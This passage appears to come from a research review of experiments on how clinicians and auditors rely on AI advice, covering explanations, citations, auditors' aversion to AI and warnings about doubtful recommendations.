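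The fault was visible in this experiment, but users can't count on that in practice. Even so, a clinician who saw a highlighted bone had to work out that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and age as a sign of pneumonia. Jabbour said that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The clinicians took part between April 2022 and January 2023. Researchers have since tested other kinds of explanation, including similar past cases and written rationales.

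### Three rounds with a fetal-age model

Nicolson and colleagues tested their fetal-age model with nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor, who estimated age from 65 ultrasound images in each of three rounds, at least a day apart. They worked without the model in the first round and saw its estimates in the second. In the third, they also saw the model's closest matches among past images, with heatmaps.

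Their mean error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates. It fell further to 14.3 days with the explanations, but that second drop could easily be chance (p = 0.6). Trust and reliance did not change significantly either. Average agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and the weight of advice went from 0.65 to 0.71. Appropriate reliance, by the researchers' definition, rose from 65.8% of estimates to 69.2%, which was also not significant.

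The participants' confidence in their own estimates rose only slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5. Practice may explain this, because everyone did the rounds in the same order and the round with explanations came last.

Results varied widely between participants, which the averages do not show. With explanations, six people's errors fell, by up to 7.1 days, and four people's rose, by up to 4.6. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images in the second round to 98% in the third, and their error fell by 7.1 days. The model's mean error was only 9.4 days, so participants could improve by following it more often, without learning to recognise its mistakes. The explanations made another participant lose interest in the model and stop looking at its estimates, and their error rose by 4.4 days.

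People who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to reduce their error more (r = −0.74 between rating and change in error). Neither experience nor earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used them to choose these people in advance.

With ten participants, the study could have missed a useful average benefit from the explanations. None of the participants had used heatmaps before. Sonographers normally measure the fetal head and compare it with a growth chart. They are not trained to judge age by eye, so they may have been more willing to defer to the model. The study is stronger evidence that clinicians can react to the same explanation in opposite ways than that explanations make no difference on average.

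### Useful explanations and influential ones

Clinicians' opinions of an explanation may be a poor guide to whether it affects them. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Depending on the patient, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, the doses an AI recommended, or the AI's doses with the features that had most influenced its recommendation.

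The AI's advice shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with prescriptions made without advice, and by 85 ml an hour when it came with an explanation. The explanation added no measurable influence, and doctors who rated explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. Some doctors commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible.

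This does not directly contradict the fetal-age study, in which ratings of helpfulness matched changes in accuracy. Nagendran and colleagues could measure only how far doctors followed the AI, because there is no agreed correct dose for treating sepsis. A doctor might find an explanation useful because it gives a reason to reject the advice. But neither result supports judging explanations by a satisfaction survey alone.

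### Right advice and wrong advice

An explanation that makes people follow advice more often will improve their results when all of the advice is right. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested this case in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, with 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays with written advice. On some X-rays, arrows marked the area that the diagnosis was based on. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a radiologist.

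The arrows raised the accuracy of the doctors who were not radiologists by 5.7 points (p = 0.042). The radiologists' gain of 3.4 points was not significant, perhaps because they already did well without arrows. The non-radiologists also rated advice with arrows slightly higher, but the arrows had little effect on either group's confidence.

"Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the advice. A doctor who accepted all of the advice without looking would have scored 100%, so the results cannot show whether arrows help anyone reject a wrong diagnosis. A senior radiologist prepared the annotations, which makes them better than those many models would produce. The experiment supports using good annotations to direct a non-specialist's attention if the advice is reliable.

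In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had scored the drugs for each patient as 0 for a poor choice, 0.5 for a fair one or 1 for the best. The researchers wrote recommendations that looked like a model's output, and a third of them were wrong.

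Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 with no recommendation, 0.384 with a right one and 0.299 with a wrong one. They scored lowest, 0.262, when a wrong recommendation appeared with a list of features from the patient's history that had supposedly led to it. When it appeared with prescribing rules of thumb instead, they scored 0.327. Their confidence was about the same throughout.

This experiment is thin evidence that explanations make decisions worse, though Nicolson and colleagues cite it as an example. Wrong advice with an explanation gave a score of 0.262, which differed significantly from the score with no recommendation. But wrong advice without an explanation gave 0.298, and the confidence intervals for the two wrong-advice scores overlap widely. The clinicians also relied far too little on the recommendations, averaging only 0.356 with them when always accepting the top one would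 have scored 0.667.

### Written rationales

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model's written explanations on 257 medical students in China. Each student chose one of five drugs for each of 15 patients, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time. Half of the students, chosen at random, saw GPT-4o's reasoning as well as its recommendation.

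The reasoning raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. It also made the students more certain of their answers, even when the advice was wrong. When the AI showed probabilities for its top two choices and the advice was wrong, the reasoning lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points when the AI gave a single recommendation.

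These students would break even if the AI were right 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or about 44%, of the time. It was right more often, so the explanations gave them a net gain of about 3 points. But abler students who were suitably unsure of themselves gained only 3.6 points when the advice was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong. Their break-even point is about 78%, slightly above GPT-4o's accuracy. With a better model, explanations would give them a net gain too, if they reacted the same way, but would still make them worse at rejecting the model's remaining errors. Practising doctors may react differently from students.

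*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 difficult cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did 12.2 points better than those without AI and 7.2 points better than those who saw the plain diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

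Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but some of their other results cast doubt on this. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, so physicians who saw the reasoning also received better advice. They still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference. However, the reasoning had no significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases in which every form of the advice was right or every form was wrong, although this also removed cases where the AI might have mattered most.

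When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with a plain diagnosis, so the reasoning did not make them better at rejecting these errors. With the list of five diagnoses, they adopted a wrong top suggestion in 80% of such cases. In this experiment, listing alternatives discouraged doubt, though one might expect it to encourage it.

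In a study published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, primary care physicians and lay people diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with several types of AI assistance. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the physicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, without a written explanation. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation, the physicians' accuracy held steady while lay people's fell. Medical knowledge may therefore protect people from a bad explanation without helping them benefit from a good one.

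### Citations as reasons

Some medical systems support their answers with sources that a doctor can open. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested one called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers. First, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. No group saw CORA's answers without the sources, so the experiment does not show how much the sources contributed to the gain.

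The physicians' judgements of the sources are more informative. The results below are for the cases where only the physician or only CORA was right.

| Physician's view of the sources | Switched when CORA was right | Kept own answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

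Chanda and colleagues see a safety risk in the 15 cases where a physician switched from a right answer to a wrong one that its citations appeared to support. The risk is plausible, but the experiment does not establish that the citations caused the switches. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, and a physician who already found an answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously.

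Physicians also missed 33 corrections by rejecting answers that seemed unsupported, though doing so preserved 23 right answers. CORA was right in 50 of these 75 cases, so poor support was a reason to check an answer further, not to assume it was wrong. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found a similar mismatch between answers and reasons. In one rare neurological case that most of the human participants got wrong, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right diagnosis but could not support it with evidence.

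### What the reviews find

Two reviews from 2026 counted results separately for trust, accuracy and wrong advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covered 45 studies of many kinds of medical AI, and 19 of those studies examined explanations. The review by Ud Din and colleagues covered only medical imaging.

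| Outcome with explanations | Jackson and colleagues | Ud Din and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and related attitudes | Up in 4 of 10 studies, down in 3 | Up in 24 of 33 studies, down in 1 |
| Accuracy of decisions | Better in 5 of 13, worse in 2 | Better in 23 of 34, worse in 1 |
| Response to wrong advice | More harm from wrong advice in 3 studies | Safer in 2 of 6, less safe in 2 |

The reviews differ so much on accuracy partly because they included different studies. Jackson and colleagues required at least 30 clinicians, while the median study in the imaging review had 10, and its reviewers rated most of their studies at high risk of bias. Ud Din and colleagues also accepted comparisons with unaided work as evidence about explanations. They count the neurosurgeon experiment as an improvement from 82.5% to 88.5%, although nearly all of the gain came from the predictions. The lower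 success rate is probably closer to what an explanation adds to a prediction.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a broader review of 140 studies, found benefits in 38 of 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 22 of the 53, including some that found benefits, some formats added mental effort or led to over-reliance. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, only 6 assessed whether people trusted the AI when trust was warranted.

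Clinicians should trust an AI less when its advice is wrong, and Jackson and colleagues describe two studies in which explanations of wrong advice had this effect. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarises an earlier review, which found that clear and clinically relevant explanations can raise trust while confusing ones can lower it. But an explanation can be clear and relevant even when the advice is wrong.

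Some explanations helped clinicians make better decisions. Ud Din and colleagues report an experiment in which 16 clinicians' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar past cases. In another, 10 clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and matched their trust more closely to the AI's performance. For prostate scans, radiologists rated heatmaps poorly, but a separate group of seven performed better with explanations based on clinical concepts. Strong and colleagues cite a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

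These results suggest that showing clinicians similar cases, opposing evidence or clinical concepts is more promising than showing them heatmaps, but most come from small studies. The largest experiment on example-based explanations had 118 participants, who were not experts, and its main results were about understanding, trust and satisfaction. More detail does not reliably help. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, adding progressively more explanation lowered diagnostic accuracy compared with the simplest display.

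### Which conditions failed

Clinicians probably missed errors most often because the explanation did not show the fault, or because they did not recognise the fault when it did. Written rationales often do not show it. Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, so readers cannot use fluency to tell them apart. In the Nature Medicine study, people often found vague rationales more convincing. The radiologists followed wrong diagnoses equally often with and without reasoning, which is consistent with this account.

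Clinicians may fail to correct a model's error even when a heatmap shows signs of it. Jabbour and colleagues' biased models produced visibly odd heatmaps, but clinicians still did much worse with those models than without AI. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* tested explanations on mammograms. Ud Din and colleagues report that, among 92 radiologists, neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions.

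Most experiments record the clinician's diagnosis but not how the clinician interpreted the explanation, so they cannot distinguish a clinician who misunderstood a heatmap from one who understood it and saw nothing wrong. Asking clinicians whether they understood is not enough. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often overestimated how well they understood explanations.

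Clinicians may also not look closely at explanations. In an eye-tracking study that Ud Din and colleagues cite, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. Nicolson and colleagues' participants spent an average of 17.2 seconds on an image with the estimate alone and 19.6 seconds with the explanations, a difference that was not significant. The extra 2.4 seconds left little time to compare a new scan with several old ones.

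Unfaithful explanations cannot account for all of these failures. Jacobs and colleagues wrote their explanations themselves, without using a model, and clinicians still did badly when the advice was wrong. Lack of authority is also an unlikely cause, because participants could reject any advice without consulting a colleague or manager.

Getting the correction right was a separate difficulty. In the neurosurgeon experiment, 31% of the changes that explanations prompted were wrong.

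## Experiments with auditors

In experiments, clinicians often followed a model that was wrong. Researchers who study auditors have mostly looked for the opposite mistake, giving too little weight to sound evidence because a machine produced it. Because these researchers almost always give auditors sound evidence, they have learned much more about what makes auditors accept a system's output than about whether auditors can correct its errors.

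### The usual task

Most of these experiments use the same scenario. A company's management proposes an estimate that makes its results look better, and the audit firm's specialist or AI system produces a less favourable figure. The auditor reads the reasons for both, learns that management would prefer to change nothing, and recommends an adjustment, the amount by which the company should correct its estimate.

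*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, an early version of the study that Commerford and colleagues published in 2022, uses a loan-loss case in which a bank's management and its audit firm disagreed about the value of the property securing the bank's loans. Property prices had risen fast, so both sides updated old valuations upward. The audit firm considered three price indices, while management considered only the two most aggressive. Higher property values mean smaller losses when borrowers default, so management set aside less for losses. The firm's evidence implied that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million.

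The adjustment measures reliance because it places the auditor somewhere between the two figures. An auditor who proposes nothing has accepted management's estimate, and one who proposes the full $28 million has adopted the firm's. The measure resembles the weight of advice:

share of the firm's evidence adopted = proposed adjustment / difference between the two estimates

An adjustment of $7 million gives a share of 0.25. The share is measured from management's figure, not the auditor's own first estimate, so it cannot distinguish auditors whom the evidence persuaded from those who would have doubted management anyway. Auditors may also propose a smaller adjustment than they think is right because they expect the client to resist.

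Researchers isolate the effect of the source by giving two groups of auditors identical evidence and telling one group that it came from a human specialist and the other that it came from an AI system. If the groups propose different adjustments, the source affected the judgement of at least one group. The comparison doesn't show which, because the group told of a human specialist may have relied on that person too much.

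The design cannot reveal over-reliance on the system. Management's figure is the biased one, so a larger adjustment always looks better, and an auditor who copied the system's figure without reading anything would seem to have done best.

### The same evidence from a person and from a system

Commerford and colleagues gave the bank case to audit seniors at the four largest firms. Seniors run much of the day-to-day work of an audit. In the early version of the paper, the researchers analysed answers from 170 seniors, who had an average of four years' experience. Some read that the evidence came from the firm's valuation specialists, and others that it came from an AI system called Amadeus. The researchers described the accuracy and reliability of both sources in the same words.

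They also varied how management had reached its figure. In one version of the case, management applied detailed market data to every loan in the same way. In the other, loan officers and credit analysts updated the property values using their own judgement. The average proposed adjustments were:

| Management's method | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
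| Uniform use of market data | $19.81 million | $11.20 million |
| Judgement of bank staff | $22.13 million | $19.94 million |

When management used market data, auditors adopted about 71% of the difference when human specialists had found it, but only 40% when the AI system had, a statistically significant gap (p < 0.01). When management relied on its staff's judgement, the gap was small and not significant. The published version also reports that auditors proposed smaller adjustments when the evidence came from AI, particularly when management's inputs were relatively objective.

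The auditors' ratings of the evidence suggest why. Auditors rated management's evidence more highly when it came from a uniform method, whether or not the firm's opposing evidence came from the AI system. But a higher rating clearly reduced the adjustment only when the opposing evidence came from the AI system. The auditors seem to have judged management's evidence the same way in both cases, but given the AI's evidence less weight against it.

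A uniform method was a poor reason to side with management. It looked objective, but it left as much room for bias as the staff's judgement did, because the bank still chose which indices to use. Changing one index would have changed the estimated value of the property securing every loan.

The difference in how auditors respond to human and AI evidence is better supported than the claim that this difference depends on management's method. The researchers excluded 29 people who misremembered either the source of the evidence or management's method. When all 199 participants are included, that dependence is no longer statistically significant. Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, so some of their reluctance may have come from unfamiliarity, and auditors who now use such tools regularly may react differently.

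### More detail about the estimate

If auditors discount a system because they don't understand its work, a fuller explanation should help. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) tested this with 98 audit managers. The case concerned a car insurer's reserve for future claims, which depends on how much people drive. Management expected travel after the pandemic to stay 16% below its earlier level. The firm's specialist expected 10%, which implied more accidents and a reserve of $588 million instead of $560 million.

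Every manager received a memo outlining the specialist's assumptions and method. For some, the memo also listed the specific factors behind the travel forecast. With the brief memo, managers proposed an average adjustment of $19.20 million when the specialist was human and $12.76 million when it was an AI system. With the detailed memo, the averages were $15.74 million for the human and $16.66 million for the AI system, so the preference for the human specialist disappeared.

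Commerford and Holman argue that auditors with little information judge evidence by its source as a shortcut, and that more detail lets them judge it on its merits. On this account, the brief memo made managers rely too little on the AI system and too much on the human specialist. The statistical support is fairly convincing for the gap with the brief memo (p = 0.02), but the rise for the AI system (p = 0.10) and the fall for the human specialist (p = 0.13) could each easily be chance. The tests are also one-tailed, which means they count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the usual p-value.

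The extra detail was sound, like the rest of the evidence. To test whether detail helps auditors recognise a fault, an experiment would need to put a fault in the detail, such as a travel forecast that counts the same trend twice. This experiment also tested reasons for an assumption, which any specialist could write down, rather than an account of how a model had processed its data.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Watson, 2024), a dissertation, comes closer to testing an explanation of how a model works. It compared the effect of telling participants how reliable an AI tool for auditing complex estimates had been with the effect of telling them how the tool worked. Participants relied on the tool more when they saw its past reliability. Information about how it worked did not significantly increase reliance, though Watson thinks the study was probably too small to detect an effect.

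A good track record is a reason to rely on a tool more in general, but it doesn't show which of the tool's estimates are wrong. A track record is also hard to compile for estimates such as loan-loss allowances, which can seldom be proven right or wrong.

### A say in the calculation

People may also rely on a system more if they have some control over it. *Control issues* (Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues, 2024) examines how providing input affects auditors' reliance on AI for fair value estimates. It connects the question to perceived control and to locus of control, which is how far people believe events depend on their own actions.

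Kathryn Holmstrom, one of that study's researchers, had earlier tested a related idea in *The Effect of Opaque Audit Methods and Auditor Ownership on Reliance* (2021). Holmstrom asked 161 auditors, nearly all seniors, to assess how much a company had set aside for warranty repairs. The audit team's own estimate was materially higher than management's. Some auditors saw a spreadsheet with every step of the calculation. Others learned that a predictive model had produced the estimate and saw only its inputs and result.

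Holmstrom also varied psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own. Some auditors chose which product characteristics the calculation should include and briefly explained their choice, while others read that their team had already chosen. All the auditors then rated how likely management's figure was to be materially wrong. A higher rating on the 11-point scale meant more reliance on the team's estimate.

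Across the whole sample, neither opacity nor ownership made a difference. Holmstrom then divided the auditors by how familiar they were with warranty estimates, and a pattern appeared:

| Calculation and who chose the inputs | More familiar auditors | Less familiar auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, chosen by the team | 5.69 | 5.46 |
| Visible, chosen by the auditor | 5.35 | 5.26 |
| Hidden, chosen by the team | 4.08 | 6.48 |
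| Hidden, chosen by the auditor | 5.38 | 5.22 |

Auditors who knew the subject relied less on the hidden calculation than on the visible one when the team had chosen the inputs (p = 0.045). Their reliance seemed to recover when they chose the inputs themselves, but that change was not significant (p = 0.12). Auditors who knew less relied most on the hidden calculation, as the theory of technology dominance predicts. Holmstrom suggests that this may have been "blind" reliance.

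These results are more a reason for another experiment than a finding, because Holmstrom made the split by familiarity after the main test had found nothing, and the average of 4.08 comes from only 12 people.

After choosing, each auditor in the study opened a sealed envelope that matched the choice, but the estimate inside was the same amount whatever they had chosen. If having this control did increase reliance among the more familiar auditors, it did so without improving the estimate.

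In a real audit, auditors' input could improve the system's estimate. Holmstrom points out that the audit team knows more about the client than the specialists who build the firm's tools, so the team might notice that one product line breaks down more often than another. But Holmstrom also notes that auditors often have an incentive to confirm management's figure. An auditor who can choose the inputs could, perhaps without meaning to, choose ones that bring the system's answer closer to that figure.

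### Systems that learn

Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, found that whether auditors distrust a system that keeps learning from new data more than one with fixed rules depends on how uncertain the estimate is. Auditors might be expected to distrust the learning system more because it is harder to inspect.

In one experiment, 100 experienced auditors received the case of an oil and gas company that had reduced the recorded value of a drilling patent by $13.2 million. The estimate from the audit firm's system implied a further reduction of $10.5 million. Some auditors read that the system's algorithms could adapt and improve over time, and others read that the algorithms were fixed. The researchers also varied four forecasts of natural gas prices, on which the patent's value depended. The forecasts swung widely and diverged in the uncertain version, while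 in the other version they rose steadily but had the same average for each year as in the uncertain one.

When prices were uncertain, auditors proposed an average adjustment of $6.59 million if their evidence came from the learning system and $4.97 million if it came from the fixed one. This difference is only suggestive, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.06. When prices were predictable, the averages were $5.74 million for the learning system and $6.73 million for the fixed one, and the difference was not significant.

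A second experiment found the same pattern among 145 people with business degrees, recruited online. They first estimated the patent's value, then saw the system's estimate and gave a final figure. Under high uncertainty, the weight of advice was 0.75 for the learning system and 0.63 for the fixed one. Under low uncertainty, the weights were 0.62 and 0.64. Trust seemed to account for part of the effect, since uncertainty increased participants' trust in the learning system but not in the fixed one.

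The final version of the study appeared in *The Accounting Review*. In Gies Business' *Study* (2025), Ulla draws the practical lesson that a firm's description of a system can significantly influence how much people rely on it. This should worry firms as much as encourage them, because participants saw no evidence that the learning system was more accurate, only a description of what it could do. In the second experiment, the system's estimate was always 20% below the participant's own first estimate. Participants who had started too low therefore received even lower advice, and the more closely they followed it, the less accurate their estimates became.

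The preferred feature, continued learning, also makes a model harder to correct, because the model can develop a new fault after the firm has tested it.

### Red flags in a colleague's charts

The experiments on estimates treat acceptance as the only sign of good judgement. A study of fraud warnings comes closer to measuring whether auditors check something that looks wrong. In *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023) asked 173 senior auditors in the Netherlands to decide whether a company's reported sales were reasonable. Most received five charts. Four were consistent with the growth in sales, but one showed a sharp fall in measures such as the number of employees and customers. A company that reports growing sales while losing customers and staff may be inventing the sales.

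Some auditors helped to develop the charts. They wrote down what data they would use and where they would get it, read how many hours they had supposedly spent on the work, and made one chart, which contained no warning. Others learned that a colleague called Sam had made all five. Everyone who received charts then saw the same set. The researchers also told them that the work was about to go over budget and that a deadline was near, so that following up the warning would seem to put both at risk.

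Of the auditors who had helped to develop the charts, 54% concluded that the sales figure needed further testing, compared with 26% of those who had inherited them. Not all of this testing concerned the warning. In the first group, 37% said they would investigate the warning itself or raise it with the client's management or their own manager, compared with 21% in the second, though this difference is less certain (one-tailed p = 0.07).

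The remedy was a memo in which Sam described the hours spent choosing sources, checking the data and making the charts. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) reports that 34% of auditors who inherited the charts with a memo wanted more work. A memo takes little effort to write, but it closed less than a third of the gap.

The memo did not explain the warning, and auditors who read it were no more confident that the charts were reliable. Li and colleagues think the memo worked by making the charts feel more like the auditors' own. If they are right, documentation can prompt people to act on an output without helping them understand it.

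The charts involved no machine learning, so the result applies to AI tools only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, since most auditors will use models that someone else built. But the problem may come from taking over a person's work rather than from using technology. In *The effects of work division and technology on auditor engagement and performance*, accounting students performed significantly worse when they divided a task with a colleague than when they divided it with a technological tool or did it alone. They also seemed less engaged when they shared the task with a colleague.

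### Aversion as self-protection

Some experienced auditors may also discount AI-based advice because it threatens their self-image, a reason that has little to do with understanding or control. Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*. Their firms constantly praise digital skills, which many of these auditors regard as their weakest.

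The researchers asked experienced auditors to rank their professional skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about their strongest skill and others about their weakest. Next, in what appeared to be a separate task, the auditors assessed an aggressive discount rate proposed by management. A discount rate converts future income into a value today, so a small change in the rate can greatly alter an estimate. A human specialist always advised that the rate was aggressive, but had relied heavily on AI in some versions of the task and less in others.

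Auditors who had written about their weakest skill gave less weight to a specialist's advice when the specialist had relied heavily on AI. They also thought less of the specialist, though the specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same in every version. Auditors who had written about their strongest skill gave the advice similar weight whether or not the specialist had relied heavily on AI.

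That comparison alone cannot show whether writing about a strength raises reliance or writing about a weakness lowers it. A second experiment therefore added auditors who wrote about their journey to work. Moone (2026) explains in *Study* that this neutral task neither boosted nor threatened their view of their skills. Auditors who had written about a strength gave AI-based advice more weight than this neutral group did. The researchers suspect that many auditors feel inadequate about AI even when nobody reminds them of it.

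*Coping with changing skill requirements* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same research, presents the exercise as a way to reduce a defensive reaction to AI. The experiments support that description better than the broader claim that auditors' aversion is not about the technology. Peecher and colleagues varied what the auditors wrote and how much the specialist relied on AI, but not how much of the AI's reasoning the auditors could see, so opacity may still be a second cause. The advice also came from a person who used AI, and auditors may react differently to a system that advises them directly.

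The researchers suggest that firms call their AI training "skill building" instead of "upskilling", which can imply that experienced staff lack expertise. The experiments did not test whether renaming the training would have the same effect as several minutes of writing.

### More acceptance or better judgement?

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given practising auditors faulty AI output to see whether they would catch it. The studies above therefore show which changes make auditors more likely to accept sound evidence. A simple calculation shows what those changes would do if the system were sometimes wrong.

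Suppose the system and management differ by an amount D, and one of the two is exactly right. The system is wrong in a share e of audits, and auditors adopt a share w of the difference whether it is right or wrong. Then:

average error = D × [(1 − e)(1 − w) + ew]

In the bank case, the difference D is $28 million, and auditors adopted 40% of it when it came from AI and 71% when it came from people. If the AI system were wrong in a tenth of audits, raising the share adopted, w, from 0.40 to 0.71 would cut the average error from $16.2 million to $9.3 million. But in the audits where the system was wrong, the error would grow from about $11 million to about $20 million.

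Under these assumptions, more acceptance helps on average if the system is right more than half the time, which is a good argument for reducing aversion to a well-tested system. But to reduce the error in both kinds of audit, auditors would have to adopt more of the difference when the system is right than when it is wrong. An experiment in which the system is always right cannot measure whether they do this.

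An exercise that reassures auditors about their own skills gives them no information about the estimate at hand, and neither does describing the system as adaptive. Both would probably make auditors more likely to accept bad estimates as well as good ones. A detailed memo is more promising because it gives auditors assumptions to check. Managers who received one relied more on the system but less on the human specialist, as might happen if they had started to weigh the evidence itself.

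Ownership could help or hinder auditors in finding errors. In the fraud study, it led auditors to do more checking, not merely to agree with someone. But the charts were accurate, and the error was in the client's sales figures. Holmstrom notes that people tend to judge their own things favourably, so an auditor who helped build a test might be slower to see that the test itself was faulty.

### The direction of error compared with medicine

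Much of the reason doctors seem to trust machines too much, and auditors too little, is the way the experiments are designed. Medical researchers often deliberately include wrong advice, which audit researchers almost never do. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues saw a model's real predictions and, like the auditors, gave them too little weight.

The choice a user faces may matter more than the user's profession. A doctor can often accept a model's diagnosis and move on to the next patient. In the audit experiments, accepting the system's figure means asking a client to report lower earnings and then defending the request. Siding with management is easier, and auditors did so most when management's uniform method gave them a respectable reason. Pursuing the fraud warning also required extra work under a tight budget, and most auditors did not pursue it.

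Ease cannot be the whole explanation, because some radiologists in the aneurysm study were willing to do the extra work of following up even doubtful marks out of legal worries. Auditors can also be blamed for ignoring a warning that later proves right, and fear of that blame might make them follow a system even when they doubt it.

Both considerations suggest that auditors who discount an AI system when it contradicts management may be willing to believe it when it agrees, though this has not been tested. If the system wrongly supported management's estimate, or wrongly rated fraudulent journal entries as normal, the auditor would have no disagreement to resolve and no awkward conversation with the client, and could cite an approved tool if anyone complained.

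## Experiments on ways to reduce over-reliance

Showing people a model's reasons has not reliably helped them reject its wrong advice, so researchers have tested other remedies. Some displays warn users when advice is doubtful. Other designs make people think about the case before they accept an answer, change whether the person or the model judges the case first, or make the underlying evidence easy to access.

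A remedy can reduce over-reliance just by making people follow the model less, but they will also reject more of its good advice. A useful test therefore measures how often people follow both correct and incorrect advice, and how much time the remedy takes.

### Warnings about doubtful advice

If users knew which outputs were likely to be wrong, they could focus on checking those. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial in Lahore, tested this idea with 72 physicians trained in using AI. The physicians diagnosed six vignettes and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six.

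One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a medical benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average of three language models' ratings. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the first (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Under the trial's registered plan, the light is red if the average rating is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 90%. If the three models give ratings of 98%, 95% and 50%, the average is 81% and the light is red. If the third model gives 95% instead, the average is 96% and the light is orange.

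Physicians can use the benchmark figure to judge how far to rely on ChatGPT in general, and the light to judge which recommendations to doubt. Because the same group saw both, the trial cannot show which one helped. The overall score also combines results from cases with sound advice and cases with flawed advice. If the warnings made no difference where the advice was sound, they raised scores by about 15 points where it was flawed. But they could have raised those scores by more while leading physicians to reject some sound recommendations.

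This is the best evidence here for a remedy that a hospital could add to an existing tool, because it comes from a randomised comparison of physicians who were given wrong advice. The gain of 7.6 points is large enough to matter, since it is just over half the 14-point gap that the 2025 Lahore trial found between physicians given sound advice and those given flawed advice. A gain of 1.4 points, the lower end of the confidence interval, would matter much less.

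### When the rating models share the error

The lights work only if the rating models flag wrong recommendations. Suppose each of three models misses 20% of them. All three would miss the same 0.8% (0.2³) if their failures were independent, but 20% if they always failed on the same cases. The two extra models would then catch no additional errors.

Language models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Replacing raters with more accurate ones may therefore make them less independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models that graded work against a rubric repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge, and using each developer's more advanced model did not remove the correlation.

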